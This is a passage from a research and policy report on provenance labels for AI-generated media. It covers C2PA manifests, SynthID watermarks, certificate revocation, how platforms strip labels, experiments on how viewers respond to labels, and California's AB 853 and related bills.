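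The programme's checks are fairly light. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit diagrams and documents about their product (Content Authenticity Initiative, *C2PA conformance program*). In the first phase they certify themselves, because auditing is complicated and C2PA wanted to start quickly (Trust Over IP, *The C2PA Conformance Program*, 2025). Golaszewski and colleagues object that nobody examines the source code or tests what the product does. TRUSTe's website seals had a similar gap, since its routine reviews did not cover P3P.

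Members of the group also have overlapping roles. Google sits on C2PA's steering committee, issues the certificates for its own phones, signs billions of its own AI images and makes Chrome. When Symantec mishandled web certificates, Google could stop trusting them without hurting its own products. It is less clear who would stop trusting Google's certificates if Google mishandled them. *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026) suggests that libraries, archives and museums could act as independent custodians. Katz works for a company that sells provenance technology, but the proposal would reduce the industry's control over it.

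### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon's Z6 III was the first serious test of what happens when a trusted camera signs something false. On August 27, 2025, Nikon released an update that let the camera sign photographs. Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack had found a flaw, and Nikon suspended the service. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

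Nikon told customers it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the camera. But PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that cameras which already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Revocation was the only way to deal with those pictures, and it works only if validators check for it, which the standard software did not do by default. When Horshack turned the check on, the false pictures failed validation.

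Golaszewski and colleagues found that the problem remained in 2026, months after the revocation. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature on a fake picture as valid. Another conforming validator, Verifieddit, rejected it, but neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

The delay compares badly with the eMudhra case, which Chrome and Firefox dealt with on the same day. But C2PA makes the revocation check optional because the only method it permits, asking the issuer about a particular certificate, reveals to the issuer what someone is looking at. The Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every photograph, so a query about one would identify a single picture. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend downloadable lists of revoked certificates, because a browser can consult a list without telling anyone, but C2PA forbids them. Browser makers already distribute such lists for websites,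 so they could do the same for pictures if the specification changes.

### Why watermarks are harder to read

A manifest is easily lost because it is stored beside the picture in the file. A watermark is part of the picture or sound and can survive ordinary resizing and compression. The best-known watermark is Google's SynthID, which OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia have also adopted. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026.

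Watermarks can still be damaged by heavy editing, and a browser faces three further obstacles in reading them. One is that detectors usually belong to the company that made the mark. EBU Spotlight (2026), a service of the European Broadcasting Union, compared the tools that companies had opened to the public by the end of the summer:

| Company's detector | Marks it looks for | Whose output it recognises |
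|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, and C2PA in the Gemini app | Google's, for the watermark |
| OpenAI | SynthID and C2PA | OpenAI's, images and audio only |
| Meta | Its own Content Seal | Meta's |
| TikTok | Invisible watermarks and C2PA | ByteDance's apps, such as TikTok and CapCut |

OpenAI and Google use the same watermarking system, but each company's public tool recognises only its own output. A browser would need the cooperation of all four companies to cover their output, whereas one C2PA validator can read manifests from any of them. Google does offer businesses a paid service that also recognises media from other widely used systems.

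The results are also a matter of probability. A hash either matches or it doesn't, but a watermark detector measures how strongly a faint pattern shows up and has to draw a line somewhere. Suppose a browser checks 10,000 pictures, of which 200 carry a watermark. Its detector finds 95% of the marks and wrongly flags 1% of the other pictures. It will flag 190 marked pictures and 98 unmarked ones, so about a third of its warnings will be false:

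98 ÷ (190 + 98) = 34%

These figures are invented, and a good detector may do far better. But a browser that scans every picture needs a very low false-alarm rate, because most pictures carry no mark. At a rate of 0.01%, only about one warning in 190 would be false. A person who checks one suspicious picture can tolerate a less accurate detector, because that picture is more likely to be marked.

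The third obstacle is security. Young and colleagues warn that public access to a detector can help attackers defeat the watermark, and recommend extra safeguards before any company makes its detector public. Anyone could study a detector that runs inside a browser. If the company keeps the detector on its own servers, the browser has to send the company every picture it checks. That would be slow and expensive, and the company would learn what people look at.

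C2PA can combine the two technologies by putting only an identification number in the watermark and keeping a copy of the full manifest in an online store. If a platform strips the manifest from the file, a browser can read the number, fetch the stored copy and verify its signature. To stop someone from attaching a valid number to the wrong picture, the manifest can include a fingerprint, a rough numerical summary of what the original picture looks like, which the browser can check against the picture it received.

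Young and colleagues regard this combination and an intact manifest as the two ways to get a result the public can rely on. They advise against showing people a result from a watermark or a fingerprint alone unless it is clearly marked as less certain. The combination still needs a detector that browsers are allowed to use and someone to run the stores. According to the report, researchers have yet to work out whether one central collection or many linked ones would be better. Either way, looking up a number reveals to the store's operator which picture the user has found.

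Detectors that look for statistical traces of AI generation need no label. Nvidia released one for video in summer 2026, intended for newsrooms, and EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demonstration version. Their output is a guess based on the content itself, so a duty to read labels could not cover these detectors.

### Who attaches labels

Several of the largest generators now attach both kinds of label. OpenAI uses C2PA manifests and SynthID watermarks. Google added manifests to pictures from its Nano Banana Pro model, which already had a watermark (Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Adobe's Firefly signs its output by default.

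Labeling has large gaps. In March 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, found that Meta did not seem to be adding manifests to images and videos from its meta.ai service, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Midjourney still embedded no manifest in August, according to Katz. A deceiver can also choose a tool that attaches no label, and then even an improved browser will have none to read.

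Cameras are further behind. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with built-in C2PA signing in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony, Nikon and Canon later added signing to some models. As of December 2026, Sony's service for photographers covers still pictures but not video.

Most people take photographs with phones, and phone makers differ in which photographs they label. The Pixel 10 signs every JPEG taken with its camera app, whether or not AI was used. Samsung's Galaxy S25 added a manifest only if the user had edited the picture with AI. Apple had not committed to C2PA by August 2026. In June it announced that iOS 27 would put SynthID marks on photographs altered with its AI tools, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026).

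PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* describes a deadlock like the one over UHF television. Camera makers told the site that they were waiting for news publishers to support the system, and publishers were waiting for more cameras. PetaPixel spent two weeks in 2025 using a new browser extension from the software company Digimarc that displayed C2PA data on any web page. The extension worked, but PetaPixel found it mostly useless because almost no photographs online had any C2PA data.

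### What survives an upload

In October 2025, The Washington Post generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained a valid C2PA label and posted it to eight social platforms. All eight removed the label. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to open (The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025)). Several of the companies had helped write the C2PA standard or publicly endorsed it.

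Indicator ran two larger tests, which measured something slightly different: whether the platform itself told users that a post was AI-made.

| Test | What the testers posted | Posts with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169, or 33%; best platform Pinterest, 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |

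Every platform except Instagram had improved in five months. Some of the remaining failures began with the generators. IPTC, the standards body for news media, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything in the March test that came from OpenAI's models, so those platforms can evidently recognise a good label when they receive one. Instagram's low rate is harder to excuse, because its owner, Meta, also made one of the three sets of generators in the test.

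A higher score in Indicator's tests would not necessarily help a browser, because a platform can read the manifest, put its own notice beside the picture and then send users a copy without the manifest. Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. The Post's result is the relevant one for software that reads labels on the user's device, and none of the eight platforms it tested kept the manifest. The test used a single video, and some platforms may have changed since. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, from October 2026, still says that most upload paths strip the data.

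This puts the share of labels that survive, one of the terms in the six-step formula, close to zero on social networks, where fakes do much of their harm. Requiring browsers to read C2PA would have changed almost nothing for the people who saw the Post's video. From January 2027, California will forbid large platforms to strip provenance data, so the same requirement could then achieve much more. For now, a browser is more likely to find an intact manifest on a site that controls its own pictures, such as a news agency's.

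### The readers available in late 2026

In May 2026, Google announced the largest expansion of label readers. Sha (2026), in *Google is Bringing SynthID and C2PA Verification to Search and Chrome*, describes how people can ask about a picture through Google Search, by circling it on an Android phone, or by right-clicking it in Chrome on a computer. The SynthID check went live in Search immediately, and TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reported that Chrome would get it within weeks. EBU Spotlight later listed it as available in both. Google promised to add C2PA checks to Search and Chrome later, and EBU Spotlight mentions them only in Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

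| Reader | What it reads | When the user sees a result |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Google Search | SynthID, with C2PA promised | On request |
| Gemini app | SynthID and C2PA | On request, after adding the file |
| Google Photos | C2PA | On opening the picture's "About" panel |
| Adobe's extension for Chrome | C2PA | Automatically, as a small "Cr" pin; details on a click |
| OpenAI's, Meta's and TikTok's websites | Mainly their own marks | On request, after uploading the file |
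| Apple Reference Image (not live in August 2026) | Apple's own record | On tapping a badge |

Only the Adobe extension shows a sign automatically. It looks for manifests on every page and puts a pin on pictures that have one, according to Adobe's *Chrome browser extension overview*. But people have to install it, so it reaches those who already care about provenance. Privacy Badger had the same limitation as a way to enforce Do Not Track.

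Usage figures are scarce. Tarre reports that people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026. By then Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos, so there was at most one check for every 2,000 marked items. The ratio is only a rough guide, because many of those checks must have involved unmarked files and nobody needs to check a picture they made themselves. But it suggests that checks on request will cover a tiny fraction of what people see. People also have to suspect a file before they check it, so they are unlikely to check a convincing fake.

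Apple is developing a separate system for photographs from its own cameras. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) describes a camera mode, found in a test version of the software, that users have to select before taking the picture. When someone taps the badge on the photograph, the phone sends the image and data from its sensor to Apple's protected servers, which check whether the camera took it. Apple says it does not receive the photograph itself. Apple can refuse pictures from a sensor that may have been compromised and withdraw earlier approvals, which C2PA validators failed to do in Nikon's case.

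According to Cult of Mac, the system apparently does not use C2PA, and people can view the authenticated pictures on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. If Apple keeps it that way, a browser on a Windows computer would find no proof of origin on an iPhone photograph, even if the browser read every C2PA label correctly.

Microsoft helped found C2PA, and its report recommends that social networks and public validation tools check and display manifests by default. But Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a built-in reader for Edge, nor Mozilla for Firefox, nor Apple for Safari. Young and colleagues suggest further research on tools that show provenance "where people are".

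The companies' own detectors are also often missing or unreliable, even where the law already requires them. In August 2026 Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies that make AI images, video or sound, and ran 243 tests. Seven of the companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the existing detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator. A browser that relied on these services would repeat their mistakes, so for now the C2PA manifest is the only label that browser makers can read reliably without the labeller's help.

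## How viewers respond to a provenance label

After a browser reads a valid manifest and puts a label beside the picture, the viewer still has to notice the label and decide what it means. Researchers have studied both steps mainly through online surveys, in which paid participants look at posts with and without labels and say what they believe. In most of these surveys, the label "AI-generated" made people slightly more doubtful of a picture, and in several it also made them doubt true claims that the picture illustrated.

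### Noticing a small label

People look at a label when there is little else on the screen. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people real and AI-generated portraits that were either unlabelled or labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". The labels changed how participants divided their attention. Their eyes stopped more often on labelled portraits, and more briefly each time, but total viewing time did not rise.

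Surveys resemble using a social network a little more closely. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), each participant looked at a single post with a small banner under the image, and some said they had missed the banner at first glance. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), participants received an illustrated guide to a C2PA-style icon before they used it, and a couple of them said they would not have noticed the icon without the guide.

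There is less evidence on whether people open the details behind an icon. The closest large-scale evidence comes from Chrome, where users hardly ever opened the panel behind a company's name. People may be more curious about a startling photograph than about a login page, but a label whose explanation appears only after a click will probably inform few of them.

Platforms also add obstacles. In February 2026, Young and colleagues shared an AI-made picture with a manifest on five platforms. LinkedIn automatically displayed a "Cr" icon and showed the details after one click. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the uploader had opted in, a step that someone trying to deceive people would not take.

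The surveys probably overstate what a label would do in a busy feed, where fewer people would notice it. In a typical result, a label lowers average belief by 0.27 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If 90% of participants noticed the label, the fall among those who noticed was 0.30. If only 20% noticed the same label while scrolling, the average effect would be 0.06. Both noticing rates are invented for illustration.

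### True claims lose belief too

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023, showing posts to 3,223 and 4,356 Americans. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th.

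The label did not significantly reduce people's stated willingness to share the post in either experiment. This matters because much of the harm from a fake comes from people sharing it.

Since all the posts were false, the experiments could not show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Participants judged true and false claims, some illustrated with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels and a third saw some wrong ones. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not:

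| Claim and image | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | More correct |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Fewer correct |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer correct |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as some reassurance. The benefit was small. They rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it did not.

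Höltervennhoff and colleagues also measured how well people distinguished true claims from false ones overall, using

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Labels slightly worsened people's overall ability to tell true claims from false ones, although the difference only just reached statistical significance. The average score, z(H) − z(FA), was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. H is the share of true claims that a person rates as true, FA is the share of false claims they rate as true, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A person who guesses scores zero. For someone with no general leaning towards "true" or "false", the drop is from about 59% correct answers to 58%.

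The study's design may make this reliance on labels look less reasonable than it is. The researchers paired AI images with true claims as well as false ones, and made some of the true claims by rewriting the captions of false posts, so a label did not indicate whether a claim was true. If AI images outside the study accompany false claims more often than true ones, some extra doubt is reasonable. But some readers would still be less likely to believe an accurate newspaper story if it were illustrated with a labelled AI image.

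Other studies disagree about how far the doubt spreads:

- *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found that labels reduced both belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.
- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar loss of belief for text, in a nationally representative sample of UK adults.
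- *It Works When It Works* found that labels on political images changed people's views of how the images were made, but not their views of whether the content was true or their willingness to engage with it.
- The Debrief reports an experiment on science posts in which the label made misinformation more credible and correct information less so.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what is labelled. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which arguments about public policy were labelled as the work of an AI or a human expert. The messages moved opinion by almost ten percentage points whatever the label, and most participants believed the labels, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih,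 2026). This does not necessarily mean the labels failed, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Some were warned that a video was fake before watching someone in it appear to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. The video still influenced their judgements of guilt, even among those who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task contributed to this result.

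### What a missing label suggests

Labels can also change how people see unlabeled pictures. Pennycook and colleagues first showed this in 2020 for fact-check warnings on headlines and called it the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan report in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* that the warnings in the first experiment lowered belief in flagged headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unflagged headlines by 0.011. People apparently assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check.

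Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels in April 2025. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether each event had happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. A label lowered belief in an image by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 standard deviations). Seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019.

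These two numbers give a rough idea of how many fakes need labels before labelling does more good than harm. If a share s of AI fakes carry a label, the average change in belief across all of them is

−0.091 × s + 0.019 × (1 − s)

Belief in fakes falls overall only if s, the share of fakes that are labelled, is above about 17%. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube that found platform labels on 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified. At that rate, belief in fakes would fall by about 0.017. At the 14% rate that Indicator's March 2026 test found for Instagram, it would rise very slightly.

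The threshold may be lower than 17%, because most of the increase seems to have come from real photographs. Belief in those rose by 0.024, which is a benefit, while belief in unlabelled AI images rose by only 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Using 0.011 in the formula gives a threshold of about 11%. But an average across all fakes treats them alike, when people who set out to deceive will make sure their pictures are unlabelled.

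*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect and gives a plausible reason. Seeing labels made people more inclined to assume an unlabelled image was human-made but also more sceptical of images in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

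One remedy, which Mitrevska and colleagues suggest, is to label human-made images too. In Pennycook and colleagues' study, adding a "Verified" mark to checked headlines removed the implied truth effect. For photographs, this would work only if most genuine ones carried a label, and very few do.

### Process and harm

A label can describe how a picture was made ("Made with AI") or warn that it may mislead viewers ("misleading"). Wittenberg and colleagues found that the second kind of wording had some advantage. In their first experiment, "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-Generated". The three labels that did not mention AI ("Manipulated", "False" and "Artificial") also reduced people's stated willingness to share. In the second experiment, a label that combined AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead reduced belief by 0.34 standard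 deviations.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference in how viewers responded to the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading". But the comparison did not fully separate the two, because smaller text under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the media.

A manifest records how a file was made, not whether its caption is true, so a browser cannot justify the label "misleading" from a manifest alone. Someone would first have to check the facts. If the aim of requiring browsers to read labels is to stop people from sharing fakes, the evidence is weaker for wording that a manifest can support than for "misleading".

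Labels that describe how an image was made can also mislead viewers. In May 2024, Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts across its platforms, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that in PetaPixel's tests, using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" triggered the label. The Jerusalem Post reported that the former White House photographer Pete Souza was among those who complained.

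The data in these files correctly recorded that people had used an AI tool on the pictures. Meta's mistake was to show the same "Made with AI" label whether someone had retouched a speck or generated the whole scene. It changed the label to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* found that clicking it still brought up the words "made with AI", followed by a note that the image might be entirely AI-generated or only edited.

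The new wording is less accusatory toward photographers but also less informative for viewers. Vague labels may also put viewers off the content. In two online experiments that simulated Bilibili and TikTok, Gong, Peng and colleagues found that people avoided content with an ambiguous AI label more than content with a clear label or none.

Labels that overstate AI's role also discourage creators from disclosing their use of it. One creator interviewed in LeeYouk used generative fill to fit pictures to a magazine layout and did not disclose it, fearing viewers would assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past. LeeYouk also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. P3P had a similar problem, because an accurate policy could make a site look worse than having no policy.

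### Broken labels on honest pictures

Feng and colleagues, who tested C2PA-style details and not just a badge, report the most worrying result for browser makers. They had 595 people in the United States and Britain rate nine pictures and videos on an imitation of Twitter, then rate them again with an icon in the corner that opened a panel showing who had made and edited each one. About half the participants saw warnings on some items that the record was "incomplete", because someone had used an editing program without C2PA, or "invalid", because someone had tampered with it.

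| What participants saw | Change in belief on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Accurate post, normal record | +0.20 |
| Accurate post, incomplete record | −0.45 |
| Accurate post, invalid record | −1.24 |
| Deceptive composite, lifestyle topic | −0.92 |
| Deceptive composite, national topic | −0.82 |

When the panel revealed that someone had combined two pictures to deceive people, belief fell by nearly a point, several times the shift that "AI-generated" labels usually produce. Belief fell even further when an accurate news picture carried an "invalid" notice. People confused a fault in the provenance record with a fault in the picture. One participant liked "the color change that indicated there could be a problem with the image", although the colour indicated a problem only with the record.

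The "incomplete" and "invalid" results each rest on only two items, and participants had just learned about the icons, so both the benefit and the damage might be smaller in practice. The confusion is still a serious problem, because a browser that displayed every mismatch as "invalid" would discredit genuine photographs that a platform had only resized.

### People who check pictures for a living

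A label can be useful even if most viewers ignore it. An editor deciding whether to publish a photograph can read the whole manifest, contact the photographer and compare the picture with others from the scene. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) likewise places credentials alongside source checks and editorial review. A mismatch that would mislead an ordinary viewer can also help a professional. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a conflict between a file and its signed history gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

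Courts could use the same records to trace a picture's history, once the faults that Golaszewski and colleagues found are fixed. Software could use them too. LeeYouk's prototype blurs the AI-generated parts of a picture until the viewer reveals them, so the viewer doesn't have to notice a badge. In a study with 15 creators and 15 viewers, viewers used the disclosures to judge posts, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently make them trust the picture.

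These uses are a strong reason to keep manifests intact as files move around the web, but a weaker reason to require every browser to display a label, because a fact-checker can open a picture in a separate validator. A display requirement has to be justified by its benefit to ordinary viewers, and the measured benefit to them is small and sometimes comes with a loss of belief in true claims.

### Choosing what to display

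The experiments support a few choices. The browser should show a short text automatically, since many people will not open a panel. It should distinguish "generated with AI" from "edited with AI" and, if possible, show the edited part. A missing or damaged manifest should not produce a warning about the picture itself. Feng and colleagues advise against green, amber and red icons for now because people would read the colours as a verdict on the content, although several of their participants asked for such icons.

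Researchers know much less about the best size, position and amount of detail for a label. Feng and colleagues tried 18 combinations of icon and wording and found no significant differences in belief, trust or comprehension. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten designs on 911 people. Participants trusted the design with the words "Content Credentials" most, but labels did not significantly change how often they said they would like, comment on or share a post. Detail has mixed effects. In a study LeeYouk cites, fuller disclosures on news articles made readers check sources more but trust the article less.

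Participants in these experiments also saw labels for minutes, whereas browser users would see them for years. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that labels may lose their effect with repetition. Browser makers are well placed to measure this. Google, for example, could test a provenance label on a random share of Chrome users, as it did with company names, before any law fixed the design.

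## What the law now requires of AI providers, platforms, cameras and browsers

None of the main laws on AI labels requires browsers or operating systems to read the labels, and no law has yet told browser makers how to display them. The laws put duties on companies that run AI generators and, in several places, on platforms that distribute other people's pictures. California will add camera and phone makers in 2028. It also came close to adding browsers. For 15 weeks in 2025, a bill that later became law included web browsers among the services that would have to show people provenance data.

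### California's plan

California's rules come from SB 942, passed in 2024, which covers AI generators, and AB 853, passed in 2025, which adds platforms, recording devices and sites that host AI models. *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), a legislative staff analysis of AB 853 for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the plan as three steps: label everything AI generates as "fake", label everything recording devices produce as "real", and make social media platforms show the labels.

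| Who | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers with over 1 million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer a visible one, and run a free detection tool | August 2, 2026 |
| Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | January 1, 2027 |
| Sites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that leaves out the required marks | January 1, 2027 |
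| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Embed a hidden mark by default | January 1, 2028 |
| Makers of browsers and operating systems | Nothing | – |

SB 942 was due to start in January 2026, but AB 853 postponed it to August to match the EU's AI Act. The hidden mark must give the provider's name, the name and version of the AI system, the date and time, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. A C2PA manifest would probably not meet that condition by itself, since a screenshot removes it, so providers have a reason to add a watermark.

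A provider that licenses its generator to another company must require that company by contract to keep the marking feature. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled it, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

Browser makers could use the detection tool. Providers must let people upload a file or paste a link, and must let other software call the tool without going through the provider's website. A browser could therefore send a picture to several companies' tools and show the results together. Providers may not keep the picture longer than they need to, or collect personal information from the tool's users unless someone leaves contact details with feedback. But they may limit access to protect their systems, and checking every picture on companies' servers would still reveal what people look at, so the tools are better suited to checking a picture when a user asks.

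### What platforms must do from January 2027

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires public-facing social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines to check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. They must clearly show users whether such data exists, which AI system or device made the content, and whether the data includes a digital signature. They must also let users inspect the details, though a link to another company's website is enough. Legislative staff justified these duties by arguing that most people encounter online content through platforms, while SB 942 alone leaves viewers to find and use a detection tool.

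This duty addresses the step that defeated The Washington Post's test video, which lost its label on all eight platforms. But the wording leaves several gaps:

- C2PA probably counts as a widely adopted specification. SynthID is one company's technology, even though others use it, so a platform might be free to ignore it.
- A platform has to report whether a signature is available, but the text does not expressly require it to check that the signature is valid. A photograph signed with one of Nikon's revoked certificates has a signature available.
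- The ban covers knowingly stripping the data. A platform that resizes a picture and keeps the old manifest has stripped nothing, but the manifest would fail a browser's check.

The ban also applies only "to the extent technically feasible". Platforms can hardly argue that keeping the data is generally impossible, because C2PA already lets them sign a new manifest after resizing.

California's law may require some messaging apps to read content labels on the user's device, because of how it defines a mass messaging service. The definition covers services that let someone send content to more than 100 people at once, and WhatsApp groups can be much larger. WhatsApp's servers cannot read its encrypted messages, so only the app on the recipient's phone could detect a label in a picture. WhatsApp might argue that private messaging is not "public-facing". If that argument fails, California will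 in effect require a messaging app to read labels on the user's device, though it does not require browsers to do so.

### What cameras must do from 2028

The camera duty applies to devices that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California on or after January 1, 2028, which seems to exempt older models still on sale. Marked photographs will therefore spread only as people replace their phones and cameras, just as UHF tuners spread as people replaced their televisions.

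The mark must give the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The statute does not require a digital signature. Ordinary unsigned metadata already records most of this information, so a manufacturer could argue that its existing cameras nearly comply. A court might disagree, but the wording leaves room for token compliance. An earlier version of the bill would have made manufacturers open secure, hardware-based provenance features to other companies' apps, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote.

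Two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had wanted a weaker rule for manufacturers. They said only a few devices could embed provenance data by default. They suggested requiring each manufacturer to offer at least one product with the feature, so that customers who did not want it would not pay for it.

### The fifteen weeks when the bill covered browsers

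CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) reproduces every version of the bill with the changes marked, so it is possible to date the browser clause exactly:

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Browsers covered? |
|---|---|---|
| March 28 | Assemblymember Buffy Wicks turns a placeholder bill into one on provenance data | No |
| May 23 | Amendments from the Assembly Appropriations Committee add "web browser" to the list of platforms | Yes |
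| June 2 | The Assembly passes the bill, 58 to 2 | Yes |
| July 15 | The Senate Judiciary Committee approves it, 11 to 0 | Yes |
| September 5 | Amendments on the Senate floor delete browsers and advertising networks | No |
| September 11–12 | The Senate passes the bill, 30 to 6, and the Assembly accepts the changes, 60 to 4 | No |
| October 13 | The governor signs it | No |

The version before the California Senate Judiciary Committee would have given large browsers the same duties as social networks. They would have had to put a conspicuous label on content with machine-readable provenance data, name the AI system and its version, and let users inspect the data, according to the committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). A switch buried in a settings menu would not have met the requirement for a conspicuous label.

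But the clause would have been a poor way to make browsers read labels. It covered a browser "that distributes content", and a browser maker could have argued that websites distribute content and browsers only fetch it. It also required a label for provenance data "detected" in content but didn't require anyone to look for that data, so a browser that never looked might have had nothing to disclose. On September 5, lawmakers added an explicit duty to detect the data, in the same amendments that removed browsers from the clause.

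The clause also applied to "any machine-readable provenance data", whether or not it was reliable. Read literally, that includes unsigned metadata, so a browser might have had to display forged metadata as prominently as signed metadata. The enacted law limits platforms' duties to data that follows a recognised specification, and it limits the display duty to data that "reliably indicates" where the content came from.

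The official analyses do not explain why browsers were removed from the bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes the September amendments as narrowing the bill's scope, partly through exemptions. The California Legislature's final summary for Assembly members mentions the removal of advertising networks but not of browsers.

Five organisations opposed the bill by the end: TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and California Civil Liberties Advocacy. The analyses quote no objections specifically about browsers. The Consumer Technology Association argued that the state was legislating before compliance tools were widely available. In April, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had complained that the "expansive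 definition" of a platform caused confusion, but that definition did not yet include browsers.

The two groups also asked whether a platform would be responsible for content embedded from other sites. That question is much harder to answer for a browser, because nearly everything it displays comes from someone else. Lawmakers may have dropped browsers because they fitted badly into a definition written for platforms, or as a concession to an industry that wanted a narrower bill. The record does not show which. In the same session they passed AB 566, which requires browsers to offer an opt-out setting, so they were evidently willing to regulate browsers in some circumstances.

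The browser clause was probably new in May 2025, rather than taken from AB 3211, an earlier provenance bill by Wicks that died on the Senate floor in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's short summary of AB 3211 mentions labelling duties for online platforms and a provenance option for recording devices, but not browsers. The summary is too brief to rule out a browser clause in that bill, but the March 2025 version of AB 853, which borrowed from AB 3211, did not mention browsers either.

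Because of the removal, a company that makes both a browser and a search engine has to show provenance data in the search engine but not in the browser. From January, Google will have to show this data for pictures found in Google Search. If someone opens the same picture on a newspaper's website in Chrome, neither Google nor the newspaper has to show it. The same applies to Microsoft with Bing and Edge.

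### AB 2713 and the download option

Wicks returned to the subject in 2026 with AB 2713. Under AB 853, platforms can let users inspect provenance data by showing it on the platform, linking to it, or letting users download the content with the data attached. Copyright owners had privately told Wicks that the download option would encourage piracy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes the remedy proposed in April, which would let users download the provenance data without the picture or video, in a format they could not easily attach to other content.

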